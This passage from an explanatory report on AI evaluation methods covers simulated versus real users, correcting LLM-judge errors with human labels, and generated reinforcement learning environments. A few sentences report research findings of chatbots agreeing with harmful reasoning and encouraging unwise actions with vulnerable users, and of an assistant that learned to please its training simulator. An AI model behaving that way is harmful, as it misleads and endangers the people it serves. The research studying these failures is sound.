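Simulated customers had an average success rate of 50% on these tasks, almost exactly the rate for speakers of Standard American English. The agent's success rate was 11 percentage points lower for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than for other Americans, and a test with only simulated customers would not have revealed this gap. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (33.4% for AAVE speakers against 52.1% for other Americans), but only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. Differences in success rates between countries were not statistically significant.

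The study doesn't show that dialect itself caused the gap, because the researchers recruited participants by race and dialect together. Researchers could test this by rewriting messages in the other dialect and giving both versions to the agent.

Changing the simulator's instructions lowered the calibration error for some groups and raised it for others. When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer an Indian name and home city cut the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and home city raised the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6. These changes are hard to interpret because the researchers re-sorted the tasks into difficulty levels each time, using only five runs per task.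 With the politeness instruction, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level. A task with a 60% chance of success would change level about three times in four by luck alone.

### Why the conversations failed

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people, and judged who was at fault. With simulated customers, the agent alone was responsible for 48.9% of failures and the customer alone for 40.0%. With real people, the agent was responsible for 24.5% and the customer for 62.2%. The real people misunderstood things, wrote ambiguously or did only part of what the brief asked.

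A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's own mistakes. The human conversations suggest that having the agent check what the customer meant would help more. However, the participants were also acting. Someone returning their own keyboard is unlikely to forget which keyboard they want, so the 62.2% figure may overstate how often real customers cause the failure.

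A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), compared 451 people with 31 simulators on all 165 retail and airline tasks in τ-Bench, using a newer agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The researchers call this an "easy mode". Simulated customers gave their details early, stayed polite and rarely complained when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

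### How real and simulated messages differ

Customer service is a narrow setting, and the people in both studies were following a script. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used conversations that people had started for their own reasons. Its framework, realsim, includes 1,000 real dialogues from WildChat and a similar public collection, in 16 domains including cybersecurity and songwriting. A model summarised the task in each dialogue, and seven user simulators then attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

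The researchers compared the real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions:

- **What users do:** their intent and the feedback they give.
- **What users reveal:** their emotions, personal details and knowledge of the subject.
- **How users write:** length, language and errors.

Six of the seven simulators were chat models playing a user. Three had a generic persona ("a human user") and three had a persona written for the task, such as an adult just diagnosed with diabetes. The seventh was UserLM. In the last three columns of the table, lower numbers mean the simulator was closer to real users.

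| | Words per conversation | Difference in feedback | Difference in personal details | Difference in number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | – | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 | 1.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini, task-specific | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 | 1.98 |
| GPT-5.2, task-specific | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 | 1.23 |
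| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 27.6 | 57.9 | 2.69 |
| Gemma 3, task-specific | 412 | 25.4 | 89.0 | 1.78 |

Every prompted simulator wrote at least twice as much as real users, and one wrote fourteen times as much. The simulators also praised the assistant far more, and most made fewer grammatical errors. These differences make the assistant's job easier. If a simulated user leaves nothing out, for example, the test can't show whether the assistant would ask for missing information.

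For all three chat models, the task-specific personas made one problem worse by increasing both the number of words and the difference in personal details. A model told to play a newly diagnosed diabetic with a family and a job tends to mention all of it, while a real person may type one line about breakfast. Adding detail to a persona is a common way to make simulated users more varied, so testers should check that it doesn't also make them more talkative.

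UserLM came much closer to real users on feedback, personal details and intent. It was worse than three of the prompted simulators at ending conversations at a realistic point, and its vocabulary was much less varied than real users'. It also missed differences between domains. For example, real users expressed sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names, but UserLM did not. When it asked for help with job applications, it rarely mentioned the former clients or coworkers that real applicants bring up.

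UserLM had an advantage because its training data overlaps with the real dialogues in the test. However, Liu and colleagues followed its developers' advice and rejected any message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25. Real users averaged about 21 words per message, so many of their messages must have been longer than 25 words. The limit therefore probably explains some of UserLM's brevity.

### Realistic users and realistic results

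A simulator can sound like a person and still give the wrong test result. Assistants do worse with UserLM than with more cooperative simulators, and the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) credits UserLM with exposing weaknesses that the others had hidden. But an agent can also do worse because the simulator makes mistakes, such as forgetting the customer's order number. In the τ-Bench study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, agents had lower success rates with each of four specialised simulators, including UserLM, than with people. The researchers attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated briefs. UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

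GPT-4o wrote much less like a person than most of the other simulators, but its calibration error was only 9.6 points, compared with 8.1 between separate batches of real people. On this measure, GPT-4o was nearly as good a stand-in for one group of people as another group was.

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, used a later version of the test to measure separately how closely simulated users resembled people and how closely they reproduced the agent's success rate. In 483 conversations with people, the agent succeeded 61% of the time. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the simulating model, a plain prompt missed this rate by 21 percentage points. A method that evolves more realistic personas scored highest on one measure of natural behaviour but missed the success rate by 34 points. That measure favoured the method, which had used the same list of behaviours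 to improve its personas, but this overlap does not explain the error in the success rate.

Kantharuban and Mueller's own system, CUE, learns from about 170,000 conversations to represent a user's behaviour as a list of numbers, then turns the numbers into written instructions for any chat model. With Gemini, it cut the error to 12 points. With a small Llama model, however, the plain prompt had a lower error than CUE (21 points against 32 to 35). They conclude that developers should check results directly instead of assuming that a more human-like simulator makes a better test.

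### Simulators trained on human conversations

The best evidence that human data improves a simulator comes from an experiment by Suh and colleagues that tested the resulting assistants with real people. They used reinforcement learning to train several copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulated user each copy trained with. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks, such as a blog post or a personal statement, and chose between two assistants' replies at each turn.

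People preferred the assistant trained with a simulator built on human messages from WildChat to the original assistant 58.1% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing chat model to the original 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. This second assistant had appeared to improve a great deal in training, but it had learned to please one kind of user. Judge models gave it an average score of 88.5 out of 100 when it talked to the role-playing model, but only 72.9 when it talked to the WildChat simulator.

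A larger role-playing model did not produce a significantly better assistant, but a larger model trained on human messages did. This suggests that chat models lack information about how people write, and that making them more capable doesn't supply it.

This result is consistent with UserLM's poor performance on τ-Bench. WildChat users mostly bring their own loosely defined requests, which resemble the writing tasks in the experiment. A customer in τ-Bench has to keep to a detailed brief over many turns, and training on WildChat gives a simulator little practice at that. Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues (2025) note in *Sim4IA-Bench* that a simulator needs different qualities for training than for evaluation, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

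Several newer simulators also learn from human conversations, but the evidence for them mostly concerns how closely they resemble real users. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes training UserLM-2.0 against a discriminator, a second model that tries to tell its conversations from real ones. The discriminator needed repeated retraining, because training against a fixed one could make the simulator less natural. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that a simulator with 9 billion parameters scored 65.7 for agreement with human conversations, just above Claude Opus 5 at 64.9. Most of its gain came from how it spread information over several turns. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains a simulator on real users' reactions in WildChat and compares its messages with the ones people wrote next. These checks are useful, but a tester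 still needs to know whether an assistant succeeds and fails with the simulator as it does with people.

### Simulators built from psychological models

Logs of ordinary chats contain few people in serious distress, so some researchers base simulated users on psychology instead. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) represents each user as a network of feelings, thoughts, behaviours, bodily sensations and outside events that influence one another. For example, anxiety may make a person avoid talking about their problems, which leaves them more isolated and then more anxious. Some links start out hidden, since people don't always recognise or report them, and the conversation may bring them out.

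SimAI has two models. The Observer reads a description of a patient and draws the network. The Actor uses the network to play the patient in a conversation with a simulated therapist. The Observer then tries to reconstruct the network from the conversation. If the reconstruction closely matches the original, training makes the Actor more likely to behave that way again.

The networks come from 516 published psychotherapy cases, which GPT-5 expanded into 3,096 patient profiles. The Actor's first practice conversations were also simulated, so it learned from clinicians' written accounts and other models, not from transcripts of real patients.

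Thirty mental health professionals and trainees each interviewed SimAI and three older patient simulators. On a five-point scale, they gave SimAI the highest average scores for authenticity (4.60) and resemblance to real patients (4.47). One participant praised its short, exhausted answers, such as "Numb". But SimAI scored only 3.87 for staying in role, compared with 4.47 for the best of the others. Li and colleagues suggest that its more varied behaviour may have looked inconsistent. The lower score is still a concern for testers, because the target model's reply is hard to judge when a patient changes character halfway through.

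All these scores measure plausibility. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't show whether the networks match what drives real patients, or whether training with SimAI helps clinicians treat them.

The researchers also used SimAI to simulate 42 vulnerable users in long conversations with three chatbots. GPT-4o had the highest average risk score and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest. The chatbots' failures included agreeing with harmful reasoning and encouraging unwise actions. Psychologists had found similar failures by playing vulnerable users themselves. This is good evidence that the chatbots can fail in these ways, but it is little help in estimating how often they fail with real patients, because nobody has compared SimAI's behaviour with that of real patients over time.

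### Checking a simulator before relying on it

Suppose the pharmacy chain from earlier wants to test its chatbot with simulated customers. It could check them in five steps:

1. **Match the scenarios.** The team collects real conversations with the chatbot, summarises what each customer wanted, and has the simulator attempt the same tasks with the same version of the chatbot. It should keep some conversations aside for the final check, because a simulator adjusted to fit one set will look too good on that set.
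2. **Compare distributions.** The team compares message length, missing information, complaints, spelling errors and the point at which customers give up. It needs the whole range as well as the averages, since a simulator can match the average length without ever writing a two-word message.
3. **Compare outcomes by user group.** The team calculates success rates and calibration errors separately for groups that may write differently, such as older customers or those with limited English. With 100 real conversations in a group, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way. With 400, it is uncertain by about 5.
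4. **Try several simulating models.** If the chatbot's score or its rank against a competitor changes with the model that plays the customer, the team should report the range. Agreement between simulators is only mildly reassuring, because most chat models share the same politeness.
5. **Repeat a small part of the test with people.** Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend a sample that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard tasks. The team can then see whether its main conclusions hold.

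The calibration error in the third step can't be negative, so random variation pushes it up. With 15 real conversations at each difficulty level and success rates near 50%, even a perfect simulator would have an error of about 10 percentage points. The team can estimate this effect by splitting the real customers into two random halves and calculating the error between them.

The measures can also miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into a simulator, such as approving broken work or dropping the user's requirements. None of four existing sets of measures detected more than six. All four missed cases where the simulated user favoured one agent over the others, a bias that is enough to spoil a comparison between products.

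The researchers' measures detected all ten faults, but the same team designed both. When the simulator ended conversations too early, some of its scores on these measures for resembling real users went up. The unaltered simulator had been writing more messages than real users, so ending conversations early brought its average number of messages closer to theirs. The pharmacy could run a similar trial by telling its simulated customers to accept any answer about doses, then checking whether its measures detect the fault.

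## Checking automatic grading against human judgement

Even if simulated customers behave like real ones, the test still has to separate the chatbot's failures from its acceptable answers. A judge model usually does this in a generated test, because people can't read tens of thousands of answers. The judge also makes mistakes, which add to any errors caused by faults in the generated messages.

### How judge errors distort a failure rate

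Two numbers describe a judge that labels each answer as a failure or not. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the standard formula for the failure rate that such a judge will report on average:

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

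When failures are rare, false alarms can far outnumber the failures the judge correctly flags. Suppose a chatbot fails on 0.1% of prompts, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are failures, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 acceptable answers. The measured failure rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the flags are false alarms. If the developer halved the true failure rate, the measured rate would fall only from 1.09% to 1.04%.

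Comparisons between systems are misleading when the judge's error rates differ from one system to the other. Stanford AIMS Lab mentions models that produce confused text under attack, and a judge may mistake this text for harmful text. For example, two chatbots might both fail 2% of the time, with a TPR of 90% for both. If the FPR is 1% for one and 3% for the other, the measured failure rates are 2.8% and 4.7%, and the second chatbot looks much less safe despite having the same true failure rate.

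Judges can also miss most defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling real transactions. In one batch it reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a way of correcting a judge with a small number of human labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any machine-made predictions, including satellite images and protein structures. For a failure rate, each label is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the estimate is:

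corrected rate = judge's average over all items + average of (human label − judge's label) over a random labelled subset

Suppose the pharmacy chain runs 10,000 generated prompts and the judge flags 4.0% of the answers. Pharmacists then label 400 answers chosen at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts:

| | Judge: failure | Judge: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists: failure | 16 | 10 | 26 |
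| Pharmacists: acceptable | 2 | 372 | 374 |
| Total | 18 | 382 | 400 |

The judge missed 10 failures and counted 2 passes as failures, so it undercounted failures by 8 in 400, or 2.0 percentage points. Adding this to the original 4.0% gives a corrected failure rate of 6.0%.

The pharmacists' labels alone would give a failure rate of 6.5% (26 of 400). The corrected rate is lower because the judge flagged 4.5% of the labelled answers but only 4.0% of all 10,000, which suggests that the random sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of failures than the full set.

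The margin of error comes from two sources, the sample of human labels and the sample of prompts:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 400 + variance of the judge's labels / 10,000)

Here the variances are 0.0296 and 0.0384, and the margin is about ±1.7 points, compared with ±2.4 points using the human labels alone. PPI's margin is smaller because most of its uncertainty comes from the 12 answers on which the judge and the pharmacists disagree, while the uncertainty of the human-only estimate comes from all 26 failures.

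The correction works even if nobody knows why the judge errs. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a student tests whether a plain-writing mode improves a chatbot's answers. The judge favours long answers and the new mode shortens them, so the raw scores show no measurable effect. The corrected scores show that the new mode helps.

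The method requires people to label a random sample accurately, and the judge must be independent of the labelled answers. If the pharmacy rewrites the judge's instructions until they fit these 400 labels, the judge will look more accurate than it is. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the margin will then be too narrow. The pharmacy would need fresh labels for the correction. Ordinary margins also fail if the team checks the result after every batch of labels and stops when it likes the answer. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers a version of the method that allows early stopping.

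### Reusing old labels

An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, rearranges the formula for the measured rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the older formula because it still works when failures are more common in the labelled set than in the test, provided the judge's two error rates stay the same. Teams often have such sets because they collect them to study the judge's mistakes. Suppose the pharmacy used an old set in which half the answers were failures. With the error rates from the table, PPI would add 19 points and give 23%, which is far too high. The older formula would give 5.7%.

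But the correction is unreliable when the judge is poor or failures are rare. In the earlier example with a true rate of 0.1%, estimating the FPR at 0.9% instead of 1% gives a corrected rate of 0.21%, and estimating it at 1.1% gives a negative number. Measuring an FPR of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 human labels of acceptable answers. For the silent judge in *Catching One in Five*, the formula gives zero or less, so it recovers none of the 23 defects.

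Assuming that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades is also risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judge models grade two small models' answers to exam questions, and measured each judge's quality as its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. A comparison on these questions that used one set of error rates for both models confidently picked the wrong one as more accurate. A team comparing two chatbots should therefore label a random sample of answers from each, at least until it has shown that the judge's error rates are similar for both.

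### How much labelling a judge saves

The pharmacists would have to label about 780 answers instead of 400 to reach a margin of ±1.7 points without the judge. The judge saves them about half the work, which is useful but far from enough to replace them.

Many teams can't expect an automatic judge to reduce the number of human labels they need by much more than half. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method of correcting its scores with a random sample of labels can cut the number needed by more than half. In their experiments the saving was often much smaller, and it exceeded half only when leading models of the time judged a far weaker one.

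In a safety test, a model's accuracy is the share of its answers that are safe. To avoid the limit, the judge has to make mistakes less often than the target model fails, so a safer model needs a more accurate judge. The pharmacy's judge errs on 3% of answers and its chatbot fails on 6.5%, so a larger saving was possible in principle. In the example with rare failures, the judge errs on about 1% of answers and the chatbot fails on 0.1%, so the limit applies.

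Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. In the case where failures are rare, *ρ*² is only about 0.07, so the judge helps at most as much as 8% more human labels would. Plain PPI would give a margin of error about three times as wide as the human labels alone, because false alarms are ten times as common as failures. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the judge's labels by their quality. A useless judge gets a weight of zero, which leaves the human-only estimate.

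A judge's rate of agreement with people, the usual evidence that it works, doesn't show any of this. If the failure rate is 0.1%, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 99.9% of the time.

Lee and colleagues tested seven automatic judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. For every judge, using human labels to measure the win rate directly worked better than using them to correct the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the judges that came closest to making correction worthwhile. The result partly reflects the correction method they chose, which gives wider margins of error than *PPI++*. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough that correcting it took fewer human labels than measuring directly.

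Adding more LLM judges helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that a large panel may amount to only a few independent votes. If their errors correlate at 0.5, 32 judges are worth about two independent ones, by the correction that Kaur applied to near-identical prompts.

### Choosing which answers people label

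A team can work out in advance how many human ratings it needs. In an example from Kim (2026), *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge. If the judge's ratings explain 70% of the variation in the human ones, 65 human ratings and 2,000 from the judge give the same precision. Even with unlimited judge ratings, the study would still need 60 human ones. The team has to estimate the 70% figure from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, the main study will be too small.

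Human labels are most useful where the automatic judge is weak, so it seems sensible to collect more of them there, though the gain is modest. Kim cites a study of empathy in which agreement between experts and a judge ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, depending on which aspect they rated. When a judge explained 80% of the variation on one kind of item and 10% on another, giving more of the labels to the second kind reduced the number needed by up to 12.9%. When the judge explained 60% and 30%, the reduction was barely 2%.

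*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and sets each item's chance of getting a human label separately, until the budget runs out. With any such scheme, the team has to reweight the results to account for each item's chance of selection. If the pharmacists labelled only the answers that were hardest for the judge to grade and skipped this step, they would conclude that the judge was worse than it is. *Metric Match* (2026) is meant instead for choosing texts that show accurately how well a judge's scores track human ones.

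The choice of which answers people read matters more when failures are rare. In the example with 100,000 answers, people could read all 1,089 that the judge flagged, find the 90 real failures among them, and then read a random 3,000 of the rest. If they found no failures in that sample, the judge would have missed failures in at most 0.1% of the unflagged answers, by the rule of three, so the true failure rate would be between 0.09% and about 0.19%. If they instead read 4,089 answers chosen at random from the full set, they would expect to find about four failures, which would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.03% to 0.25%.

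### When experts disagree

All these corrections treat the human label as correct. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers on eight five-point scales, such as empathy and likelihood of harm. The psychiatrists first practised together for 90 minutes, but their ratings still agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between the answers, was between 0.09 and 0.30, and values below 0.40 count as poor. Some of the psychiatrists' largest disagreements were on answers about suicide and self-harm.

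Most of this disagreement came from different standards rather than carelessness. On the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and explained in an interview that a high grade required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A colleague required only that the chatbot not claim to provide therapy and that it suggest professional help. When the more lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave a 2 in 96% of cases, and averaging those grades gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's view.

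In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) found much better agreement on a similar subject. Clinicians at Spring Health, a mental health company, rated 90 simulated conversations using a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot failed to provide crisis resources when they were needed. The clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a judge model's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The clinicians shared an employer and received feedback along the way, which probably helped them agree.

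The form helped too, but partly by settling disputed questions in advance. For example, it classes a failure to remind the user that the chatbot is an AI as less than ideal but unlikely to cause harm, a point on which the psychiatrists in the other study disagreed. A detailed form makes labels consistent, and a team that uses one should publish it so that others can see how it settled such questions.

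A judge can also be consistent without matching experts. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (2026), the safety scores hardly changed when the researchers switched to another judge model or repeated the simulations. But the correlation between the judge's ratings and those of 27 clinicians, over 488 ratings, was only 0.49. By the formula from Dorner and colleagues, adding a judge like this to a set of human labels helps about as much as collecting a third more labels.

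Agreement figures also need a close look. Ten clinicians rated conversations for *SAFE-Teen* (2026), and their agreement was mostly about whether a safety criterion applied to a conversation at all. They struggled to agree on the right balance between safety approaches.

To check how much its result depends on who does the labelling, the pharmacy can have several pharmacists label the same 400 answers and calculate a corrected rate from each pharmacist's labels. If one finds 26 failures and another finds 40, the corrected rates are 6.0% and 9.5%. The ±1.7-point margin doesn't account for this difference between pharmacists, and more labels from the first pharmacist wouldn't reduce the difference.

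### Whether generated prompts behave like human-written ones

PPI corrects for wrong labels but not for unrepresentative prompts. If the prompts are synthetic, 6.0% is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate on those prompts, but it may be far from the rate for real customers, no matter how many answers the pharmacists label.

One partial check is to compare how difficult generated and human-written prompts are. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends writing them in pairs about the same content and giving both to a panel of models. Suppose pharmacists write a prompt about each of four dangers, two generators do the same, and 12 models answer everything. The table shows how many of the models fail:

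| Danger | Pharmacists | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two painkillers with the same ingredient | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Adult syrup for a small child | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Blood thinner with a herbal remedy | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Cough medicine with alcohol | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Generator A's prompts are easier than the pharmacists' by the same amount each time, so the team can correct for the difference. Generator B's prompts are all about equally difficult and don't follow the pharmacists' order. They seem to measure something else, which no simple correction will fix.

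A real check needs more pairs. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests 20 to 50 human-written items and a correlation above 0.8 between the two sets of difficulties. These cut-offs rest on a simulation, so they are rules of thumb. With 20 pairs, an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.55 to 0.92, and with 50 pairs, about 0.67 to 0.88. A small panel of models adds more noise. If nearly every model passes nearly every prompt, as often happens with rare failures, the prompts hardly differ in difficulty, so there is little to compare.

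A high correlation also doesn't show how often customers ask each kind of question. The quality of the human-written half of each pair depends on who wrote it. If the pharmacists write tidy, complete questions because they know what information matters, the generated prompts may match theirs and still look nothing like what customers type.

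## Building and hardening reinforcement learning environments

The pharmacists in the last example could correct a wrong failure rate after the test. But in reinforcement learning, the model has already learned from a wrong grade by the time somebody notices it. Developers also have to check the software that responds to an AI agent's actions during training, because any part of it can be wrong.

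### What an environment contains

If the pharmacy chain wants to train an agent to handle repeat prescriptions, one task might be to move a customer's prescription to another branch. The environment needs a state, which here is a database of invented customers, prescriptions and stock. It also needs tools, such as functions that look up a customer or transfer a prescription, and a scoring rule to determine afterwards whether the agent completed the task.

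Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe an environment mathematically as a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a set of observations *O*, a reward function for each task, and a transition function:

*T*: *S* × *A* → *S* × *O*

The transition function takes the current state and the agent's action, and returns the new state and what the agent observes. If the agent calls the transfer tool, the database changes and the agent receives a confirmation. The agent never sees the whole database, so it must infer the state from the tools' replies.

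Either a language model or an ordinary program can implement *T*. A language model can invent a plausible reply to each tool call, as OpenAI's simulator did in the replays described earlier, but its reply to the tenth call may list a prescription as active even though the agent cancelled it in the second. A program with a database avoids this error because it records the cancellation. It is also faster and cheaper, because it needs no model call at each step.

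### Why training needs thousands of tasks

In group relative policy optimisation, a common training method, the model attempts each task several times and training compares the attempts with one another. An attempt with reward *R* gets an advantage of:

(*R* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing.

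If a model attempts a task 16 times with a success rate of *p*, the chance that the group is wasted because every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails is *p*^16 + (1 − *p*)^16. This is close to zero for a task that the model solves half the time, but 44% for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time, and 85% at 1% or 99%. Tasks therefore become less useful for training as the model comes to solve them almost every time.

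Training also uses many attempts. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on its models of that name, describes training on 1,568 tasks per step with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts per step. No real pharmacy could let an untrained agent work on its records that often. Environments built by hand are safe to use, but there are few of them. τ²-bench, the successor to the customer service test described earlier, has three.

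A model that trains in only a few environments may also learn their quirks. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model in 10 environments, its performance on outside benchmarks fell sharply. Training in 100 environments produced large gains, and training in 526 produced larger ones.

### How Agent World Model builds an environment

Agent World Model, the system that Wang and colleagues released in February 2026, builds environments with almost no human input. GPT-5 does the writing, in five steps:

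1. The model starts from the names of 100 popular websites and invents similar services, such as shops and travel agencies. Filters keep those where users create or change records, remove near-copies and limit the most common categories, which leaves 1,000 scenarios.
2. It writes ten tasks for each scenario. The tasks come before the database because they determine what the database must contain, much as a software team starts from its users' requirements.
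3. It designs the database and fills it with records that make every task possible from the start.
4. It specifies the tools and then writes their code. An average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.
5. For each task, it writes a program that compares the database before and after the agent's attempt. A judge model reads this comparison together with a record of what the agent did, and chooses one of four verdicts: completed, partially completed, agent error or environment error.

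The system runs each piece of software as soon as the model has written it. If the software crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. The databases worked 88.3% of the time, the sample records 88.2% and the tool code 86.8%. If failures at these stages were independent, about two-thirds of environments would pass all three without a repair. Most repairs took one extra attempt. The whole process cost about $57 per 100 environments.

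Environments that run can still contain bugs. Wang and colleagues had two other models inspect 100 of the finished environments, and the models found bugs in 74% and 83% of them. The bugs made 14.0% of tasks impossible according to one model and 11.5% according to the other. For EnvScaler, a similar system, the corresponding shares of impossible tasks were 57.1% and 46.8%.

Impossible tasks do more harm in training than in a test. An attempt at such a task can earn full reward only if the judge wrongly accepts it, so whatever the model learns from the task is probably bad. The fourth verdict, environment error, is meant to catch these cases and came up in about 4% of attempts during training.

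In a manual inspection, 44% of the bugs involved unusual inputs that the code did not handle, such as missing or extreme values. Generated environments are therefore least reliable in the unusual situations where developers most need to know how an agent behaves. For example, a generated pharmacy may accept an agent's mistaken order for 10,000 packets of a medicine when it should return an error message.

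Wang and colleagues also checked for variety and found no duplicated functions across environments. This shows that the environments differ from one another, but it doesn't show that they resemble real services. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) finds that checks for correctness are well established, but methods for measuring diversity, complexity and realism need more research.

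### What the training achieved

Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model in 526 of the environments and tested them on three outside benchmarks. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls tools correctly, τ²-bench tests customer service, and MCP-Universe tests tool use on real online services. The table shows the scores of the middle-sized model, including a version trained with tools that GPT-5 simulated.

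| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| Tools simulated by GPT-5 | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
| EnvScaler | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| Agent World Model | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

Agent World Model was the only method that improved all three scores. EnvScaler did best on τ²-bench, perhaps because it builds its environments from existing tasks that resemble the benchmark. Judging by the percentages, the model solved 20 of 179 tasks on MCP-Universe instead of 12, which is a large relative gain but only eight more tasks.

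The gains were also concentrated on easy tasks. On BFCLv3, the score rose 26.7 points for tasks that need few tool calls and 1.1 points for the hardest group.

One part of BFCLv3 tests for hallucination, for example whether a model calls a tool when no suitable tool exists. The middle-sized model's score on this part fell from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues suspect their scoring rule, which penalises any reply that is not a correctly formatted tool call. Their environments also include no tasks that the agent should refuse. A pharmacy agent trained this way might learn to always call a tool, even when it should tell the customer to see a doctor.

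Wang and colleagues also compared scoring methods and found that models trained with both the database comparison and a judge generally did better than those trained with either alone. When GPT-5.1 judged the same 100 attempts five times each, its verdict varied for 9.2% of them. A judge may be this consistent and still be wrong, as the previous section showed.

### Matching difficulty to the model

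The middle-sized Qwen3 model failed every attempt at 23.7% of its training tasks. Some of these tasks were presumably impossible and others too hard, and the computing power spent on them was largely wasted.

*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts task difficulty before training. It starts with 100 existing tasks in which an agent uses the command line, measures how often the model solves each one, then chooses among six ways to rewrite it. A rewrite can make the task harder, easier or merely different, while keeping the same skill or moving to a related one.

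The system predicts the success rate *p* after each kind of rewrite and scores it by how close it comes to 50%:

score = exp(−(*p* − 0.5)² / 0.08)

Suppose the model solves a task 90% of the time. A harder version using the same skill is assumed to lower this to 65%, which scores 0.75. A harder version using a related skill would lower it to about 74%, which scores 0.49, and a version that is different but no harder would leave it at 90%, which scores 0.14. The system therefore chooses a harder version using the same skill. These changes in success rate are fixed guesses, so the new task may turn out harder or easier than intended.

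A language model then rewrites the instructions, files, reference solution and tests together, because a change to one usually requires changes to the others. The new task is accepted only if its reference solution earns full reward.

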